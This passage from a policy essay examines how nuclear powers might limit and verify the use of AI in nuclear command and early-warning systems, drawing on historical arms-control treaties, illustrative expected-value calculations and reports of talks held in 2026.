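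Inspectors would learn more from reading the program, including how to defeat it. Someone with a copy of the model that filters radar data can search for inputs that make it discard signs of a real missile, so the model's owner would have good reason to refuse access. Even full access might not show whether the limits are being followed, because learned models are hard to inspect.

The two sides would also have to agree on which systems to inspect. Su and colleagues report that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning, making decisions and directing forces. Both governments could honestly declare that they had no AI in NC3 but be referring to different systems. According to ORF, states without nuclear weapons argue that the difficulty of verification intensifies the security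 dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other.

### What states could show a rival

A published doctrine is the easiest limit to offer or break, but it may do more good at home than abroad. Once a government has written that no software may rank launch options, an officer or legislator can cite that rule when a contractor proposes such software. A general promise of human control would give them much less basis for objecting. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed 20 principles on military AI, which included sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. France and the United Kingdom signed, but the United States and China did not, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*.

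Governments would benefit from exchanging information about testing even if they distrust each other. Engineers could describe how they look for false alarms and share recordings of natural effects, such as the sunlit clouds that Soviet satellites misidentified as missile launches in 1983. The other side could run those recordings through its own system. It couldn't confirm its rival's results, but each country is safer if the other's warning system improves.

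War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) proposes a common numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. Reactor engineers estimate the chance of a serious accident by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which have long operating records. AI has no such record in nuclear command, and an estimate of launch risk would be far too low if safeguards that seemed independent relied on the same model. A ceiling would make officials look for such shared weaknesses, but they couldn't prove to a rival that their system met it.

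A notification is easier to check when it concerns something visible. The United States and Russia warn each other before certain missile launches and have risk reduction centres that operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001, they used the centres to reassure the Kremlin that American defensive measures weren't aimed at Russia. A state could use the same channel to report that its AI had raised a false alarm. The other side might be unable to confirm this, but it would still welcome an explanation if it had seen bombers starting their engines. A state could easily hide a false alarm that caused no visible reaction.

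Rivals could check some limits on alert posture from space, because satellites can photograph bombers on a runway and mobile launchers outside their garages. But a missile in a silo looks the same whether its crew can fire it in a minute or a day, so limiting its readiness would require a physical change, such as storing the warhead elsewhere, and inspectors to confirm it. Since 1998, India has proposed a resolution calling for states to take nuclear weapons off alert, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. States that did so, though, might race to restore readiness in a crisis, and whoever finished first could be tempted to strike.

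Hardware interlocks can enforce some limits whatever the software does. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026) describes proposals for mechanical locks that need two keys and for "data diodes", one-way links that would carry intelligence to human operators in a command centre. A typical diode has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so no data can travel back. Inspectors could examine a demonstration model without seeing any code. In a similar demonstration under New START in 2019, Russia showed American inspectors its Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle.

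A diode does not stop a false warning from travelling in the permitted direction, and a state could hide a second cable from inspectors. Interlocks therefore protect a state well against some of its own accidents but do less to reassure a suspicious rival. Interlocks and exchanges about testing are still worth having without verification, because a state benefits from its own safeguards even if the other side cheats.

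### The price of an open option

Option value is the value of postponing a choice until more is known. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance AI will prove reliable for some critical task in nuclear command. Relative to not using AI, using reliable AI brings a gain of 10 and using unreliable AI brings a loss of 100.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 | −45 |
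| Ban permanently | No gain and no loss | 0 |
| Wait and learn | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 | +5 |
| Wait, with a 10% added risk of premature adoption | 5 − 0.1 × 100 | −5 |

Waiting looks best if the government really does wait for the evidence, because it then adopts AI only if the system proves reliable and otherwise loses nothing. But if keeping the option open adds a 10% chance of adopting a faulty system too early, with a loss of 100, waiting becomes worse than a permanent ban. The two policies are equally good when the added risk is 5%, so the dispute is about whether the real risk is higher or lower than that.

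An extra option can hurt a government if its successors may choose badly under pressure or if its rivals react to the option's existence. This differs from standard decision theory, where an extra option cannot hurt someone who always chooses well, because they can ignore it.

A defender of waiting could dispute the other numbers. If reliable AI prevented false alarms that might have led to war, the gain from it might be 100 instead of 10, and waiting would be worth 40 even with the added risk. A system adopted too early might also work. If its prospects were no worse than those of AI adopted today, a 10% risk of premature adoption would reduce the value of waiting to 0 rather than −5.

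Other changes make waiting look worse. The value of +5 assumes that a government will find out whether the AI is reliable, which may be impossible for a task such as recognising a real nuclear attack. If the government's tests wrongly approved one in ten unreliable systems, that alone would reduce the value of waiting to 0. The risk of premature adoption also accumulates, and at 1% a year it passes 5% after just over five years.

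### What could make a government adopt too early

Equipment for nuclear forces stays in service for a long time because replacing it is expensive and can introduce new faults. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sends messages to its nuclear forces. AI that the Pentagon buys while it renews its nuclear command, control and communications systems could also last for decades, even if engineers update the model. Once an AI program merges the data from separate sensors, a government may stop training officers to compare the feeds themselves and stop paying to maintain the old displays. If the program later proves unreliable, restoring the old method could take years.

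In a crisis, a half-tested system could enter service overnight. A program on trial in a command post may already receive live data, and a commander who expects an attack has a strong reason to switch it on. The same program would be much less dangerous in a laboratory with no connection to the command network.

Rivals add to the pressure by hedging. At the summit in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He meant AI in general, but a Chinese planner can't assume that nuclear command is an exception. If China prepares its own system as a precaution, American officials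 have a new reason to adopt theirs early.

### Two choices from the first arms talks

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar choices in the talks that led to their first strategic arms agreements in 1972. They kept the option of arming one missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and gave up most kinds of missile defence.

The United States first tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, in 1968. In 1970 it proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. The United States began deploying the missiles that year and lost its lead within about five years. The Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, which made them a threat to American silos.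 In 1974, Henry Kissinger, who had helped direct the American side of the talks, said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully.

Each side could observe the other's missile tests, so each could have checked a ban on testing, but only before the tests were finished. Removing the weapons later proved much harder. START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect.

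The negotiators were more successful with missile defence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they banned space-based and other mobile defences before anyone could build one that worked. The ban began with field testing and left laboratory research legal. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that this was partly because neither side could observe the other's laboratories. The two governments were to review the treaty every five years, and either could leave with six months' notice. When the Soviet Union built a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, American satellites spotted it, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

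Common Dreams' *We Need Reykjavik 2.0 to End the Nuclear Threat*, an opinion article, recalls that Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate all nuclear weapons at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. The deal failed over a limit on field testing, because Reagan would not confine his Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, to the laboratory for ten years. The article probably overstates how close the world came to abolition, since both leaders would have met fierce resistance at home. But Reagan did turn down a very large offer to keep the option of a space-based shield, which the United States never deployed.

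The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. That December, President George W. Bush ordered the military to field interceptors against long-range missiles by 2004, before the Pentagon had finished testing them. They have hit their targets in only just over half of their intercept tests. North Korea now has missiles that may be able to reach American cities, so the freedom to build interceptors had some value, but the government fielded them too early once the limit was gone.

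Neither case closely matches AI, because a state can easily test a program in secret, which it can't do with a long-range missile. A similar rule for AI could allow research on copied data but forbid any connection to working command equipment. A rival could not observe a violation, so each government would depend mainly on its own inspectors to enforce the rule.

### Making restraint reversible

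As a middle option between a permanent ban and complete freedom, a government could pledge not to use AI for a particular task for five years, then review the evidence. Suppose the pledge reduced the added risk of premature adoption from 10% to 2%, and there was an 80% chance that the government would lift it for AI that proved reliable. The pledge would then be worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = +2, which is better than either a permanent ban or waiting without a pledge.

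The pledge would need a rule for what happens when a review ends in disagreement. If the restriction lapsed, a government that wanted to adopt AI could block the review. If it continued indefinitely, defenders of freedom of action would have reason to fear that it was really a permanent ban. The 1972 treaty solved this by staying in force while allowing either side to withdraw. Requiring six months' notice would also discourage a government from adopting AI in the middle of a crisis, though it could still break its promise in secret.

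Different tasks need different rules because some failures would do far more harm than others. If the harm from unreliable maintenance software is only 1 and the other numbers stay the same, adopting it now is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 5, so there is little reason to restrict it. For software that could release a weapon by itself, the harm might be 10,000. An added risk of one in 2,000 would then cancel the entire benefit of waiting, which makes a permanent ban easy to justify. A reversible pledge best suits uses between these extremes, such as merging data from several sensors, where the benefits could be large but a hidden error could mislead a president.

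### Talks at the end of 2026

The nuclear powers held many talks about nuclear risk in 2026 but agreed on little that anyone could check. In February, American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva to discuss a possible multilateral treaty, according to UNN's *US holds talks with Russia and China on nuclear arms control* (2026). China had already said it would not join three-way arms control talks at this stage. The American side said the next logical step was a discussion among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

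Those five already meet in the P5 process. The United Kingdom took over as chair in September 2025 and held two meetings by December on nuclear doctrine, perceptions of risk and practical steps to reduce risk (British account, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). France has chaired the process since September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration*, 2026). The process would be a natural place to compare testing methods, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not members.

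The United States and China made the clearest progress on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Neither agreement deals specifically with nuclear command, and China's account gave few details.

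Before the Shenzhen summit in November, American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions and a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Russia was more cautious than China about formal limits on AI. The South Korean journalist 최, in *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, attributes Russia's caution to fear of losing military discretion. If that is right, Russia objects to more than the unsettled definitions it complained of at the UN, and better definitions might not be enough to get its agreement.

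The leaders left AI out of their joint declaration. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, Reuters reports, though China's foreign minister promised further coordination at working level. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons but, like Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, does not cover the use of AI for warning and advice. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

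The European Council on Foreign Relations considers an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches one of the more feasible next steps. Russia already has such agreements with both other countries, but the United States and China have none with each other. The council says China voluntarily notified the United States and other countries of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, while 최 reports criticism that China skipped the usual procedure in July 2026. Both accounts could be true if China gave some notice but less than other countries expected.

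The council also suggests that China open a risk reduction centre like the American and Russian ones. Officers there could warn their counterparts within minutes that an AI system had raised a false alarm. The planned channel for AI incidents may be too slow for this if diplomats run it.
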